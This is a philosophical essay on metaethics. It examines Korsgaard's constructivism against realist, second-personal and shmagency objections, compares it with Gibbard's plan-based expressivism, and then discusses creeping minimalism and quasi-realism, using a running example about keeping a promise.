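But this account of concepts does not by itself refute substantive realism. The answer to 7 down in a crossword solves a problem, yet what the answer is doesn't depend on what the person doing the crossword thinks. A realist can likewise agree that "ought" names the solution to Ana's problem and add that helping Ben is the solution because of a fact independent of her will. To refute the realist, Korsgaard needs to show that the solution comes from the act of willing itself.

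### From reflection to the value of humanity

Suppose that Ana notices how much she wants to hear the band. Korsgaard thinks that another animal's desire would simply move it, but that Ana can ask whether to act on hers. The argument continues as follows:

1. Once Ana has asked this, she can act on the desire only if she takes it to be a reason.
2. To take it to be a reason, she must endorse acting on it as a matter of principle, and the principle must be her own.
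3. Which principles she can endorse depends on her *practical identity*, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
4. She could give up almost any particular identity, but if she gave them all up she would have no reasons and could not act.
5. She needs some such identity because she is human, meaning a reflective animal that needs reasons.
6. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must treat her humanity as valuable too.

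For example, Ana thinks of herself as Ben's friend. As his friend, she can't endorse the principle of dropping friends for concerts, so she rejects it. Korsgaard holds that obligations come from rejections of this kind, as people suggest when they say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that".

Now suppose Ana asks why it should matter that she is Ben's friend. She might answer that people need friends and that their lives are poor without them. This reason comes from the needs of human beings in general, not from her friendship with Ben, and by giving it she treats those needs as important. Korsgaard uses a similar argument against communitarians, who say that people get their values from particular communities. If they say this because everyone needs a community, they are already arguing on behalf of humanity as a whole.

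The last step of the argument is the most doubtful. Ana also needs oxygen to act, but she need not value being an animal that breathes. Korsgaard can answer that Ana's humanity, unlike oxygen, is the source of her reasons. But we can value something without valuing its source, as a jeweller can prize a pearl without prizing the irritation in the oyster that produced it. Korsgaard's argument therefore needs a further idea, which she takes from Kant, that things are important only because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important. A realist about the value of friendship will deny that friendship is important only because it is important to us.

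### Why Ben's reasons are reasons for Ana

Even if Ana must value her own humanity, it doesn't follow that she must value Ben's. Consistency requires her to accept that his humanity gives *him* reasons, but she might accept this and still go to the concert. Korsgaard sees this gap in earlier arguments of the same type. She adds that even if consistency did require Ana to respect what Ben values, Ana would owe this only to herself, when she is supposed to owe it to Ben.

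Korsgaard tries to close the gap by arguing that reasons are public. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language for sensations that they could not, even in principle, communicate to anyone else. In such a language, any word that seemed right to the speaker would be right, so the speaker could never use a word wrongly. Korsgaard takes this to show that when we bind ourselves to a meaning, it must be possible to bind other people in the same way. She thinks the same is true of reasons, which also set standards that we can fail to meet.

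Korsgaard uses ordinary conversations to argue that reasons are not private. If Ben calls Ana's name in the street, she can walk on, but she will then be ignoring him. If he asks her to come at nine and she says that her bus arrives at half past, they will probably settle on half past nine. Korsgaard thinks it natural to say that they have reasoned together and reached one decision. If reasons were private, each would have to consult their own reasons and announce the result, repeating this until the two results happened to match.

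Ben can also ask Ana how she would like it if he left her on the pavement with all her boxes. She would resent it and think that he owed her better. If she thinks he would owe her this simply because she is a person, she has to admit that she owes it to him. She could say "but I am *me*", but Korsgaard thinks that nobody who really listens to the question can be satisfied with this, because to hear Ben's words as words is to acknowledge that he is someone too.

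These examples show that people share reasons all the time, often without deciding to. But understanding someone's reason is not enough to make it one's own. When Ana plays chess with Ben, she may see exactly why he has reason to move his queen without having any reason to help him. In a footnote, Korsgaard makes the more modest claim that other people's demands are *candidates* for being reasons, just as our own desires are. This is plausible, but it would allow Ana to consider Ben's need for help and turn it down.

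### Demands that people address to each other

Stephen Darwall thinks we can't derive obligation from one person's reflection. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines that you are standing on someone's foot. You might move because his pain is bad and you can stop it, but that would be a reason for anyone able to move you. Or you might move because he demands it and has the authority to do so. This second kind of reason depends on people's ability to make claims on one another and hold one another accountable.

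Darwall's account fits promises well. Ben can insist that Ana come, complain if she doesn't, forgive her, or release her from the promise. Their mutual friend can say she ought to go but can't release her. For Darwall, moral obligations are what people, as members of the moral community, have the authority to demand of one another. If Ana feels guilty at the concert, she is holding herself to the same demand others could make of her.

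Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, raises a related worry about Korsgaard. Suppose I promise myself to smile at strangers more often. If I am too grumpy to smile at you, I have broken a promise that concerns you, but I have not wronged you. By contrast, Ana wrongs Ben if she stays away. Samuel doubts that Korsgaard can explain the difference, because she starts with people's authority over themselves and then extends it to others. He prefers Fichte and Hegel's idea that nobody is an agent until they stand in relations of recognition with other people.

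Darwall still has to explain where the authority comes from, since a mugger can make demands too. He argues that when we hold people accountable, we already presuppose that we and they share an authority as free and rational persons. A realist can accept this and say that Ben's authority over Ana is a normative fact, which they presuppose because it is true. So Darwall better describes what Ana owes Ben, but we still need an argument about what makes her owe it.

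### Can someone be her own legislator?

Elizabeth Anscombe thought the idea of legislating for oneself was absurd. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she compares it to treating each of a person's decisions as a vote, which always produces a majority of 1–0. Legislation, she says, "requires superior power in the legislator". She held that the moral "ought" came from belief in divine law. Without that belief, she thought, "ought" is like "criminal" in a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal courts.

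Korsgaard agrees that obligation requires a lawgiver. Her philosophy department can require its own students to take a logic course, but it can only advise other students to take one, however good its reasons are. But she denies that a lawgiver's authority comes from power. If a sovereign's authority consisted in the ability to punish, a crime that someone got away with would not have been a crime. She finds the authority within a single person. The "thinking self" decides what to do, and the "acting self" accepts the thinking self's right to govern but can still disobey. When we disobey, we punish ourselves with guilt and regret.

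This is a fair answer to the point about power, but Alvarez and Ridley (2007), in *The Concept of Moral Obligation*, defend Anscombe with a better argument. A law is supposed to give Ana a reason to act that holds regardless of her other reasons. If she has merely adopted a rule of conduct, she should be ready to revise it when she finds reasons against it. They think calling her rule a law only obscures its status.

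In *Reason, humanity, and the moral law*, G. A. Cohen (1996) sharpens the difficulty with two arguments he finds in Hobbes. The first is that a law you make binds you, because you can't deny its authority without contradicting your own will. The second is that it can't bind you, because you can change it whenever you like. At least one of these arguments must be invalid, but neither is easy to dismiss. On the second argument, Ana could repeal the law about promises on Friday night.

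A Kantian can reply that Ana may change her law only on a principle she could will universally, and that "repeal any law that becomes inconvenient" amounts to having no law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* also points out that, on Korsgaard's view, the moral law is a principle of reasoning rather than any one person's decree. If people were bound only because they had legislated, evil people would not be bound.

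This stops Ana from repealing the law, but makes it less clear in what sense she made it. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, presents the problem as a dilemma: if something already settles which laws Ana should make, her making them is redundant, and if nothing does, her choice is arbitrary. He thinks Korsgaard explains at most why Ana needs some practical identity, and says too little about which ones to adopt. Morality may rule out a few, but it does not determine which of the rest she should adopt.

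Reath's discussion of Rousseau suggests how a Kantian might accept part of this. A citizen who asks why she should obey a law will want to know what made it a good law to enact, and hearing that she helped to enact it won't satisfy her. Reath concludes that Kant did not introduce self-legislation to explain why the moral law binds us. O'Shea recommends Christian Wolff's older idea that we don't create the law but can make it our own by using our reason. I think this is the most believable version of self-legislation, but a realist can accept it too, so Korsgaard can't use it to show that realism is false.

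### Cohen's Mafioso

Cohen also imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He has sworn to kill someone, and he could not live with himself if he broke his word. If obligations come from practical identities, he seems to be obliged to kill.

In her reply to Cohen, Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso has a real obligation of a kind, but she thinks he has a deeper obligation to give up his role. On her view, if he keeps asking why it matters to be strong and honourable, he will find that it matters only because his humanity does, and he will then have to value humanity in general, including his victim's. This reply depends on the two most doubtful steps in her argument, from having an identity to valuing one's own humanity, and from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's. Without those steps, the Mafioso could keep reflecting and still have no reason to give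 up his code.

Cohen also objects to the appeal to identity, in a passage that the blogger Matthew Wang Downing quotes. He says that he could give nothing to people dying far away, think this wrong, and remain entirely himself. He might even reflect that it was typical of him to be so selfish. Ana could similarly skip the move and think it typical of her. Korsgaard can reply that constant lapses would destroy an identity even if one lapse need not. But then the threat to Ana's identity doesn't explain why she must keep *this* promise.

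### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard's more recent work relies less on what people happen to value about themselves. In *How We Can Be Free*, she argues that conforming to the categorical imperative is *constitutive* of action, or part of what it is to act at all. Such views are called constitutivist, and they are appealing because, on these views, the norms apply to people whatever they care about.

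David Enoch makes the standard objection to constitutivism in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, but this gives her no reason to follow them unless she has a reason to play chess. Similarly, suppose Ana learns that she doesn't count as an agent unless she obeys the categorical imperative. She can say she is happy to be a "shmagent", someone as much like an agent as possible but without whatever is constitutive of agency. If she needs a reason to be an agent instead, constitutivists have not explained where all reasons come from.

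Constitutivists often reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already looking for a reason to do something, which is what agents do. So Ana can't raise the question from outside agency, but Enoch doubts that this helps. If someone forced us to play chess for the rest of our lives, we still might have no reason to try to win.

Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, replies that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right. Ana's promise can give her a reason to help Ben even if she had no reason to make the promise. But a promise does this because people ought to keep their promises. Constitutivists still have to explain why facts about agency give us reasons when facts about chess do not, and they can't appeal to a norm they haven't yet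 derived.

### The realist's answer to the normative question

In *The Practical Turn in Ethical Theory*, FitzPatrick (2005) develops a realist response to Korsgaard and examines how her approach works for Kant's principle that we must treat humanity as an end in itself. Korsgaard thinks this principle can bind us only if we derive it in a purely constructivist way, without first assuming that humanity has value. But her argument seems to show only that an agent must *regard* her humanity as valuable. Either it really is valuable, in which case the realist is right about at least one value, or the agent can act only under the illusion that it is.

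Korsgaard could reply that this distinction is useless to someone who has to decide what to do, since nobody can deliberate while treating all her reasons as illusory. But a belief we can't do without may still be false. The reply works only if "valuable" was never meant to describe anything, so this part of her argument depends on her account of normative concepts and can't also support it.

Realists can also tell Ana more than "it is a fact that you must". They can point out that Ben is relying on her and has a sofa to get down three flights of stairs. Korsgaard thinks this helps someone who doubts whether morality requires the act, but not someone who doubts whether moral requirements have any authority. But if Ana accepts everything about Ben and still asks why she must go, it is hard to see why she would stop asking when told that she will lose her practical identity if she doesn't.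 Either answer will satisfy her only if she already cares about what it mentions or sees that she should.

### Street's version without universal laws

Sharon Street accepts that reasons come from the practical standpoint of agents but denies that there are any reasons all agents must share, a view called Humean constructivism, after David Hume. O'Shea explains that, on this view, the main limit on Ana's laws is that they must be consistent with one another. She can't, for instance, require herself always to maximise profit and also never to profit from unsafe working conditions. If she values being someone her friends can rely on, she has a reason to help Ben, even if she hasn't noticed it. Someone whose values are consistent but don't include reliability or friendship has no such reason.

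Street therefore doesn't need the argument that everyone must value humanity, and O'Shea's charge of arbitrariness doesn't undermine her view, because she never claimed to avoid arbitrariness. But her view implies that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who values nothing except other people's suffering, has most reason to torture them and is not making any mistake. Street accepts this, and thinks such a person would be so unlike any human being we know that our intuitions about him should not count for much.

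## How do the plan view and the law view differ?

Gibbard and Korsgaard both start from someone who has to decide what to do, and neither thinks people had to notice a special kind of fact before they could use the word "ought". Gibbard also speaks of people requiring things of themselves, which sounds a lot like making laws. Their differences are easier to see if Ana says that promises mean nothing to her.

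### Four questions about a norm

| | Fact view | Plan view | Law view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the norm bind? | Anyone the fact is about | Anyone whose situation the plan covers | Every rational agent |
| Does it bind someone who rejects it? | Yes, since rejecting a fact doesn't change it | Yes, according to those who plan that way | Yes, because willing anything commits her to it |
| Where does its authority come from? | The fact itself | No single source | Her own will |
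| What is a disagreement about it? | A conflict of beliefs | A conflict of plans for the same situation | A conflict of answers to a shared practical problem |

On the plan view, "bind" could mean two things. The friend's plan requires Ana to go even if she has stopped caring about promises, so in one sense the norm binds her. In another sense it doesn't, because the plan commits only the people who accept it, and Ana doesn't. If the friend says that it binds her anyway, the friend is making another judgment about how to live, and Carla, who thinks Ana should take the ticket, will deny it.

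Korsgaard thinks Ana has failed to reject the norm, because she still needs reasons, and needing them commits her to respecting other people. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls this a very strong form of intersubjectivity rather than objectivity. On Korsgaard's view, some moral judgments are true from every possible agent's point of view, but their truth still depends on those points of view. A realist could accept these judgments and say that Korsgaard has the explanation backwards, because every point of view supports them only if it is responding to something that is true anyway.

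The views also differ over authority. Korsgaard says that our ability to reflect on our actions "confers on us a kind of authority over ourselves". Gibbard doesn't look for such a source of authority. If Ana asks why she should keep her promise, he can only mention Ben and the sofa, and whether these are good reasons is again a question about what to do.

This may make the plan view look too weak. Korsgaard recalls that Hobbes distinguished counsel from command, and a friend who has worked out what to do in Ana's place seems to be offering only counsel. Part of Gibbard's answer is that people also plan what to feel. In an example from *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard 2007), you eat a piece of cake that he had hoped to have, and he feels a flash of resentment. He then reflects that you had as much right to it as he did, and the resentment may subside. He couldn't choose to stop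 resenting you, but his judgment worked much as a plan would. A friend who plans guilt and resentment in this way, for the case where Ana stays away, is offering much more than counsel. The friend's plan could also include letting Ana off if Ben releases her, but this still doesn't explain why only Ben can release her.

All three views allow the friend to say that Carla is mistaken about Ana. On the fact view, Carla believes something false. On the plan view, the friend rejects Carla's plan. On the law view, correct practical reasoning would rule out Carla's answer, whether or not she ever finds this out.

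### What each view can say against Caligula

The next example replaces Ana with a tyrant, Gibbard's Caligula, who aims only to make other people suffer. His aims are perfectly consistent. He knows all the relevant facts, including what his victims' suffering is like, and he has no hidden pity that anyone could appeal to.

A realist can say that the victims' pain is a reason not to torture them and that Caligula is wrong to think otherwise. Gibbard can say this too. He plans not to torture people even for the case of being Caligula, and he can plan to resent anyone who does. But he can't show that Caligula is inconsistent. Caligula's answer to questions of right and wrong is coherent, and Gibbard says that his metaethics "leaves room for any coherent answer whatever" to such questions.

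But a view can leave room for an answer without implying that the answer is correct, just as English grammar permits the sentence "the moon is made of cheese". Gibbard therefore differs from Street, who concludes that a coherent Caligula would have most reason to torture people. On Gibbard's view, saying this means agreeing with Caligula about what to do if one is Caligula, and the plan view doesn't require anyone to agree.

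Korsgaard hopes to show that Caligula is not as consistent as he seems, because treating his own aims as reasons commits him to valuing everyone's humanity. If this argument works, she can use premises he can't give up to show him that he is wrong, which neither Gibbard nor the realist claims to do. But the argument relies on the same two doubtful steps as her reply about the Mafioso, and Caligula is a harder case because he doesn't think he owes anyone loyalty or honour.

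Accusing Caligula of inconsistency may also seem odd, since the worst thing about him is what he does to other people. Korsgaard can answer that he is inconsistent because he ignores his victims' claims on him, so the two complaints are not separate. That answer depends on her view that reasons are public. Without it, she would be criticising him for failing to govern himself, and his victims could reasonably feel that she had overlooked what he did to them.

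### How much consistency can deliver

Caligula first appears in *Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard 1999), a review of Korsgaard's lectures. The title refers to the hope that people who lived consistently would have to be moral. Gibbard asks how much of morality follows from consistency. Caligula is a natural test, because if a consistent Caligula is possible, then not all of morality does.

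Gibbard doesn't think that consistency is trivial, however. In his Tanner Lectures he borrows an example from Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber pistol, but you can pay to take it out. How much would you pay? Now suppose that the pistol has four bullets and you can pay to take out one of them. Most people say they would pay less in the second case, but orthodox decision theory implies that they should pay more:

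1. The four-bullet game gives you the same chances as a game with two rounds. In the first round you play with three bullets and can't buy any out. If you survive, you play with two bullets and can pay to take out both.
2. If you don't pay, your chance of surviving both rounds is 1/2 × 4/6 = 1/3, just as it is with four bullets. If you do pay, it is 1/2, just as it is with three.
3. So taking out one of four bullets should be worth as much to you as taking out both of two.
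4. Taking out both of two bullets is worth more than taking out a single bullet, since either way you end up with an empty pistol.
5. So you should pay more in the four-bullet case.

The argument assumes you care only about surviving and how much money you will have if you do. Gibbard admits that the principles behind such arguments are controversial, but he thinks we would have to give up more of our intuitions if we rejected these principles than if we kept them.

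Anyone who satisfies these principles acts as if they assigned a number to each possible outcome and chose the option with the highest average. But the principles do not determine what the numbers should measure. Caligula can use the amount of suffering. If he has to choose between torturing ten people for certain and a one-in-two chance of torturing thirty, he takes the gamble, because it averages fifteen victims rather than ten. He is as consistent as a utilitarian who uses the same arithmetic to prevent suffering.

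Gibbard's account of what is wrong with inconsistent plans doesn't help against Caligula either. A set of plans is inconsistent if no complete plan could include them all. Caligula's plans are consistent, because the complete plan to cause as much suffering as possible on every occasion includes them all.

Gibbard does draw one conclusion from the nature of planning itself. Suppose Ana decides on Monday that Ben's need for help counts in favour of going, and finds this so obvious that she has no further reason for it. She can't plan for Saturday if she gives Monday's conclusion no weight and starts again every morning. So she has to treat the fact that something seemed obvious to her as some reason to accept it, though later reflection may overturn it. Like Korsgaard's argument, this one starts from something Ana can't avoid doing and finds a commitment in it. But it commits her only to some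 trust in her own judgment, and Caligula can trust his own judgment too.

### Restating Korsgaard in Gibbard's terms

In *Metaethics and Its Discontents*, Nadeem Hussain and Nishi Shah argue that Korsgaard has not yet given us a rival to expressivism, although we have so far treated the two views as rivals. They rely on a distinction between what makes an act right and what it is to judge that it is right.

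Brushing your teeth is good for you because it reduces plaque, but goodness is not the property of reducing plaque, and someone can call brushing good without thinking about plaque. Likewise, a religious person might hold that we ought to follow a rule because God commands it, without holding that "we ought to follow it" *means* that God commands it. Ethics studies what makes acts right, and metaethics studies what it is to judge them right.

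Suppose Korsgaard tells Ana that it would be wrong to stay away because Ana can't will that everyone break promises for the sake of concerts. This seems to be a claim about what makes the act wrong. A non-naturalist could agree, and add that wrongness is a further property the act has as a result. Gibbard could also agree, and add that to judge the act wrong is to plan in a certain way. He would then be planning to act only on principles that everyone could will, which is a coherent plan.

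Hussain and Shah use Gibbard's earlier norm-expressivism to work this out in detail for Korsgaard's account of taking the means to one's ends. Korsgaard says that to will an end is to give oneself a law to realise it. She also has to explain how people can fail to take the means to ends they will, which would be impossible if willing an end were the same as pursuing the means to it.

In their restatement, when Ana says that she wills to be at Ben's by nine, she expresses her acceptance of the norm "be at Ben's by nine". Korsgaard takes that norm to be equivalent to "take the means to being at Ben's by nine", so Ana can't sensibly wonder whether she should take the means. But she can still fail to catch her bus, because she can accept a norm without doing what it requires. The expressivist can therefore keep both parts of Korsgaard's account.

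Korsgaard also says that willing is essentially first-personal, which may seem hard to reconcile with the fact that the friend can talk about what Ana wills. Hussain and Shah answer that when the friend says that Ana wills to be there by nine, the friend describes Ana as accepting a norm and also expresses a norm of the friend's own. This second norm requires anyone in Ana's state to go on to accept that they must take the means. Someone who only wanted to describe Ana's psychology could not say this. Korsgaard cares about the contrast between taking part in normative thinking and observing it from outside, and an expressivist can draw that contrast too.

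They point out that Hare long ago defended his own expressivist theory as a reading of Kant. Some philosophers now hold both kinds of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Lenman uses constructivism to explain how people can justify moral claims to one another, and expressivism to explain what those claims mean. On his view, the trouble with someone like Caligula is a breakdown in how people deliberate together, rather than a flaw in his private reflection.

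Hussain and Shah made the same kind of argument about realism in an earlier companion paper, *Misunderstanding metaethics* (2006). If both arguments succeed, Korsgaard's claims about willing are compatible with either theory and can't be a reason to reject either one.

### A reply for Korsgaard

Korsgaard complains that expressivists describe moral language from the outside, as if they were anthropologists and not people with decisions to make. This is a weak objection to Gibbard, because he can explain what planning is and also plan, just as a linguist can explain what promising is and also make promises.

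She could instead say that once we have shown every agent must accept a principle, it makes no sense to ask whether the principle is true. Hussain and Shah doubt this, since an error theorist might hold that agents can't help having a false belief. They add that even if the demonstration did justify the principle, we would want to know why. We learn about tables by looking at them, but a theory of knowledge still has to explain what about tables and eyes makes looking a good method.

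Korsgaard's best reply is to reject their distinction in this one case. A chess move is legal because the rules permit it, and being legal is nothing more than being permitted by the rules. She can say that, likewise, being the right thing to do is nothing more than being the solution that correct practical reasoning gives to the agent's problem. To judge that an act is right is then to draw the conclusion of such reasoning. This explains both what the judgment is and what makes it correct.

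Understood this way, her view does compete with Gibbard's. Suppose Ana sees that she can't will her principle as a universal law, and then asks, "Shall I act on it anyway?" Gibbard thinks this question makes sense, and that people could answer it differently without misunderstanding the word "ought". On the view just described, Ana has already answered it, and if she thinks it is still open, she no longer understands what she was asking.

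Schwartz and Velasco (2019) have tried to supply the theory of meaning that Hussain and Shah think constructivism lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of their theory, a moral claim is true if idealised agents would endorse it through practical reasoning.

One of Gibbard's examples shows why he would object. Two canoes have capsized, and a father can rescue either his own daughter, who is further away, or two children of strangers. Suppose we discover that, under certain favourable conditions, we would judge that he ought to rescue his daughter. If we describe those conditions in purely psychological terms, such as being calm and well informed, Gibbard thinks it doesn't yet follow that the father ought to rescue her. We also have to decide that we should trust judgments made in those conditions, and deciding that is planning. If we call the conditions "ideal" and *mean*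 that we should trust judgments made in them, the conclusion follows, but we have used a normative word to explain normative words.

Korsgaard would have to answer that the nature of willing determines which reasoning is correct, so that we need neither psychology nor a prior judgment about whom to trust. She would then have to meet the shmagency objection again. Hussain and Shah are therefore right that she can't defeat expressivism just by showing that agents have certain commitments. But she has a rival theory if she can defend the stronger claim about what rightness is.

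### Laws that are plans

Scott Shapiro's theory of law gives a reason to doubt that we have to choose between plans and laws, as the names of the two views suggest we do. In *Legality* (2011), Shapiro, a legal philosopher who builds on Bratman's work, argues that legal systems are institutions for planning and that laws are plans, or norms that work like plans.

Shapiro uses this idea to solve a puzzle about legal authority. Legislators can make law only if some rule authorises them to, but it seems that somebody must already have had the authority to make that rule. Shapiro answers that officials share a plan about who will do which part of the planning. They don't need legal authority to adopt it, since people can make plans without anyone's permission.

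Something similar could happen on Saturday if Ben's helpers agree that Carla will decide who carries what, and she tells Ana and the friend to take the sofa. Carla has then made a plan for other people to carry out, and it does much of what a law does. They no longer have to argue about the sofa on every landing, and they can follow her instruction even if they would have started with the boxes.

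However, Shapiro's theory is about legal systems, and a legal system can exist without deserving obedience. If an emperor's officials share the right sort of plan, his cruellest decrees may be valid law, but this doesn't show that anyone ought to obey them. The theory supports the claim that planning and law-making can be the same activity, but not Korsgaard's further claim that there is a law that every agent, including Caligula, makes merely by acting. That further claim separates her from Gibbard, who could readily call the norms we plan for one another "laws".

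### Existence, function and ethics

Gibbard and Korsgaard have little to disagree about over what exists. Neither posits non-natural properties to explain Ana's obligation. This separates them from traditional non-naturalists, but not from the relaxed realists who say moral truths need no such properties.

Gibbard and Korsgaard disagree more about the function of normative concepts than about ontology. Gibbard thinks "ought" is for settling what to do, while Korsgaard thinks it names the solution to a practical problem. A realist can accept either account of the word's function, but will add that the word also describes something.

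Whether Ana may go to the concert and what Caligula ought to do are both ethical questions. Gibbard and the realist can give the same answers to them for the same reasons. Gibbard denies that Caligula has most reason to torture people, while Street accepts that he does. Their disagreement is also at least partly ethical, even though Street derives her answer from a theory of what reasons are.

The question of whether Caligula is consistent is harder to classify. If Korsgaard's argument is sound, anyone who wills anything must respect other people. Gibbard could accept that conclusion and still keep his theory of what normative claims express. His theory allows every coherent plan, and he would have learned that fewer plans are coherent than he thought.

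## If everyone can say that there are moral facts, what is left to dispute?

Ayer thought that moral sentences only express feelings, so he was not willing to say it is true that Ana ought to help Ben, as Gibbard is. After Ayer, many expressivists adopted minimalism, the view that calling a claim true, or saying that it states a fact, adds nothing substantial to making the claim. Minimalism lets them accept nearly every sentence that realists have used to state their view, so it is hard to say what the two sides still disagree about.

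### From "she ought to" to "it is a fact"

Minimalists begin with equivalences that few people would ordinarily question. McPherson (2022), in *Expressivism without Minimalism*, gives three:

- The sentence "S" is true just in case S.
- It is a fact that P just in case P.
- Something has the property of being F just in case it is F.

With these, Ana's friend can argue:

1. Ana ought to go.
2. So "Ana ought to go" is true.
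3. So it is a fact that Ana ought to go.
4. Going is what Ana ought to do, so going has the property of being what she ought to do.

On Gibbard's view, someone who asserts the first line expresses a plan for being in Ana's position. If the other lines only restate it, someone who asserts them expresses the same plan. An error theorist can resist only by rejecting the first line.

Many philosophers who are not minimalists accept the equivalences too, but think they need explaining. On a correspondence theory, "cats are mammals" is true because the sentence describes part of the world as being a certain way, and it is that way. Minimalists think the equivalences cover everything there is to know about truth, facts and properties. They say we have the word "true" because it is convenient. If Ana trusts Ben, she can say "everything Ben told me is true" without repeating it all.

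Minimalists usually hold that a sentence can be true or false only if it is declarative and there are standards for when to assert it. "Hooray for bears!" expresses an attitude but isn't declarative, so we can't reply "That's true". "Ana ought to go" meets both conditions, so expressivists can explain why "That's true" is a good reply to Ana's friend. They also don't have to tell people that there is no fact of the matter about whether child abuse is wrong.

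### Blackburn's quasi-realism

"Quasi-realism" is Simon Blackburn's name for the project of starting from an expressivist account of moral thought and showing that we are still entitled to speak of moral truth, fact and knowledge. He can use the equivalences to show quite easily that moral facts exist, but it is harder to show that they are independent of our attitudes.

Like Kramer, Blackburn treats it as a moral question whether Ana would still have to keep her promise if nobody cared about promises. The friend disapproves of her staying at home even in that case, where the friend wouldn't care either, and disapproves of that indifference too. According to Blackburn, we express this kind of unconditional attitude when we say that an act would be wrong whatever anyone thought.

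Golub (2017), in *Expressivism and realist explanations*, distinguishes this from a second kind of independence, which concerns what *makes* an act wrong. Blackburn accepts this second kind too. He says that cruelty is abhorrent because of "all those hideous things" about it that offend us, not because it offends us. Likewise, if Ana stayed away, her act would be wrong because Ben is relying on her, and the friend's disapproval would be no part of the reason.

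An expressivist can now accept both of the theses that define realism, existence and independence. A traditional realist will want to add that moral facts are *really* there, as part of the fabric of the universe. Blackburn takes such additions as either emphasis or further moral claims, and he can accept them as such. A useful test for realism therefore has to go beyond what Golub calls "metaphysical foot-stomping".

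James Dreier named this difficulty the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. "Minimalism sucks the substance out of heavy-duty metaphysical concepts", he wrote, and it is hard to limit it to truth, because the same reasoning applies to facts and properties, and then to reference, belief and representation. Expressivists used to say that beliefs represent the world while plans direct action. But if every state we can express with a declarative sentence counts as representing something, then the friend's plan represents Ana as having to go, and the contrast between beliefs and plans disappears.

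The problem is at least as awkward for expressivists as for realists. Expressivists offered their view as a way to avoid Mackie's strange facts and the puzzle of how we could know about them. McPherson points out that if expressivists also believe in objective normative facts, they may have to explain why their own judgments are a reliable guide to those facts.

### What explains the friend's belief?

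Most attempts to solve the problem rely on explanation, but some explanations don't help. A realist might say that what it is for an act to be wrong has nothing to do with our attitudes. Golub replies that an expressivist can agree, by treating this as one more question about what makes acts wrong. Other realists, such as Nicholas Sturgeon, say that moral facts have effects, as when the injustice of a regime causes a revolution. A test based on this would exclude most non-naturalist realists, who deny that moral facts cause anything, and could count Gibbard as a realist, because he is an expressivist who has been readier than many realists to accept such explanations.

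Dreier's own answer is that the two sides differ over what it is to have a normative belief. A realist explains the belief that Ana ought to go as a relation between the believer, Ana's going, and the property of being what she ought to do. Gibbard explains it as a state of planning. He can grant that going has the property, but he doesn't use the property to explain the belief. Dreier's test therefore allows minimalism everywhere except in the explanation of what normative judgments are.

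*The Question of Realism* (Fine 2001) distinguishes whether the claims in some area are factual from whether they are fundamental. A naturalist can think it is a fact that Ana ought to go, but not a fundamental one, because it consists in further facts about promises and the people who rely on them. An expressivist of the older sort denies that the claim is factual at all. Fine understands both issues in terms of a basic concept of reality, and tries to settle them by asking what holds in virtue of what. If two people disagree about whether "Ana ought to go" is factual, they should also disagree about what believing it consists in.

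Matthew Chrisman pointed out that Dreier's test has trouble with false beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a witch next door is not related to any witch, so we can't explain their belief by mentioning one. The test has a similar problem with error theorists. They think normative beliefs purport to describe normative facts, but they don't think there are any such facts or properties, so they won't use them to explain the beliefs. Dreier's test would then count error theorists as expressivists.

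Matthew Simpson suggested in 2018 that we should ask about representation instead. Realists and error theorists think the word "ought" has its meaning at least partly because of what it refers to, or purports to refer to. Expressivists can agree that it refers, in the minimalist sense, but deny that this explains its meaning.

### Golub's dilemma

Golub (2021) argues in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism* that Simpson's test also fails and that no better one is available. Gibbard and Blackburn think of themselves as realists about tables but not about norms, so they need a test that classifies them this way.

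Suppose "representation" means a general relation between words and the world, the same for "table" as for "ought". A thoroughgoing minimalist denies that any such relation explains the meaning of any word, so by this test they are not realists about tables either. Suppose instead that it means causal tracking. People use the word "table" as they do partly because tables affect their senses. A minimalist can accept this and deny that anything similar is true of "ought". But Enoch and FitzPatrick also deny that "ought" tracks anything causally, because they think normative facts have no effects, so this test would wrongly count them as non-realists.

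| What explains the word's meaning? | "Table", for a minimalist | "Ought", for Gibbard | "Ought", for Enoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, as a general relation | No | No | Yes |
| Causal tracking | Yes | No | No |

A good test would give "yes" for tables and for Enoch, and "no" for Gibbard. Neither row does this, but we could combine them by calling someone a realist about a subject if they accept either kind of explanation.

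Golub admits that the combined test may sort everyone correctly, but objects that its first row uses an idea of reference that minimalists reject. Enoch, for instance, thinks that anyone who believes an act is wrong should intend to avoid it, and that this rule makes most sense if "wrong" refers to wrongness. He adds that evolution led people to value things that happen to be valuable, such as reciprocity. Other non-naturalists suggest that some normative properties are so basic to reality that they attract our words like magnets. A minimalist thinks that these philosophers are wrong about reference in general, but that doesn't seem to make the minimalist an anti-realist about ethics, just as a scientist who is a minimalist about truth can still be a realist about electrons. Golub concludes that, for a minimalist, expressivism is compatible with realism "pure and simple".

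That objection requires too much of a test. An atheist can state what theists believe without believing it, and a minimalist can do the same with Enoch's view of reference. Gibbard and Enoch do disagree, and the combined test describes their disagreement. But Golub is right that they disagree about how words get their meaning, so a win for Gibbard would not show that there are fewer moral facts than Enoch supposed.

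Others respond to the same argument by saying that if minimalism implies that Gibbard and Enoch have nothing to argue about, that is a reason to reject it. Golub sees minimalism as a way to combine the attractions of expressivism, which explains well why moral judgments guide action, and realism, which takes moral truth seriously.

Dreier returned to the problem in *The Real and the Quasi-Real* (2018), which reviews the main proposals. He worries that if minimalists adopt a test like Simpson's, they may be unable to make sense of robust realism about anything. But he thinks different ways of drawing the distinction suit different purposes, and doesn't look for a single correct one. The table supports this, since asking about reference separates Gibbard from Enoch, while asking about tracking separates Gibbard's view of "ought" from his view of "table".

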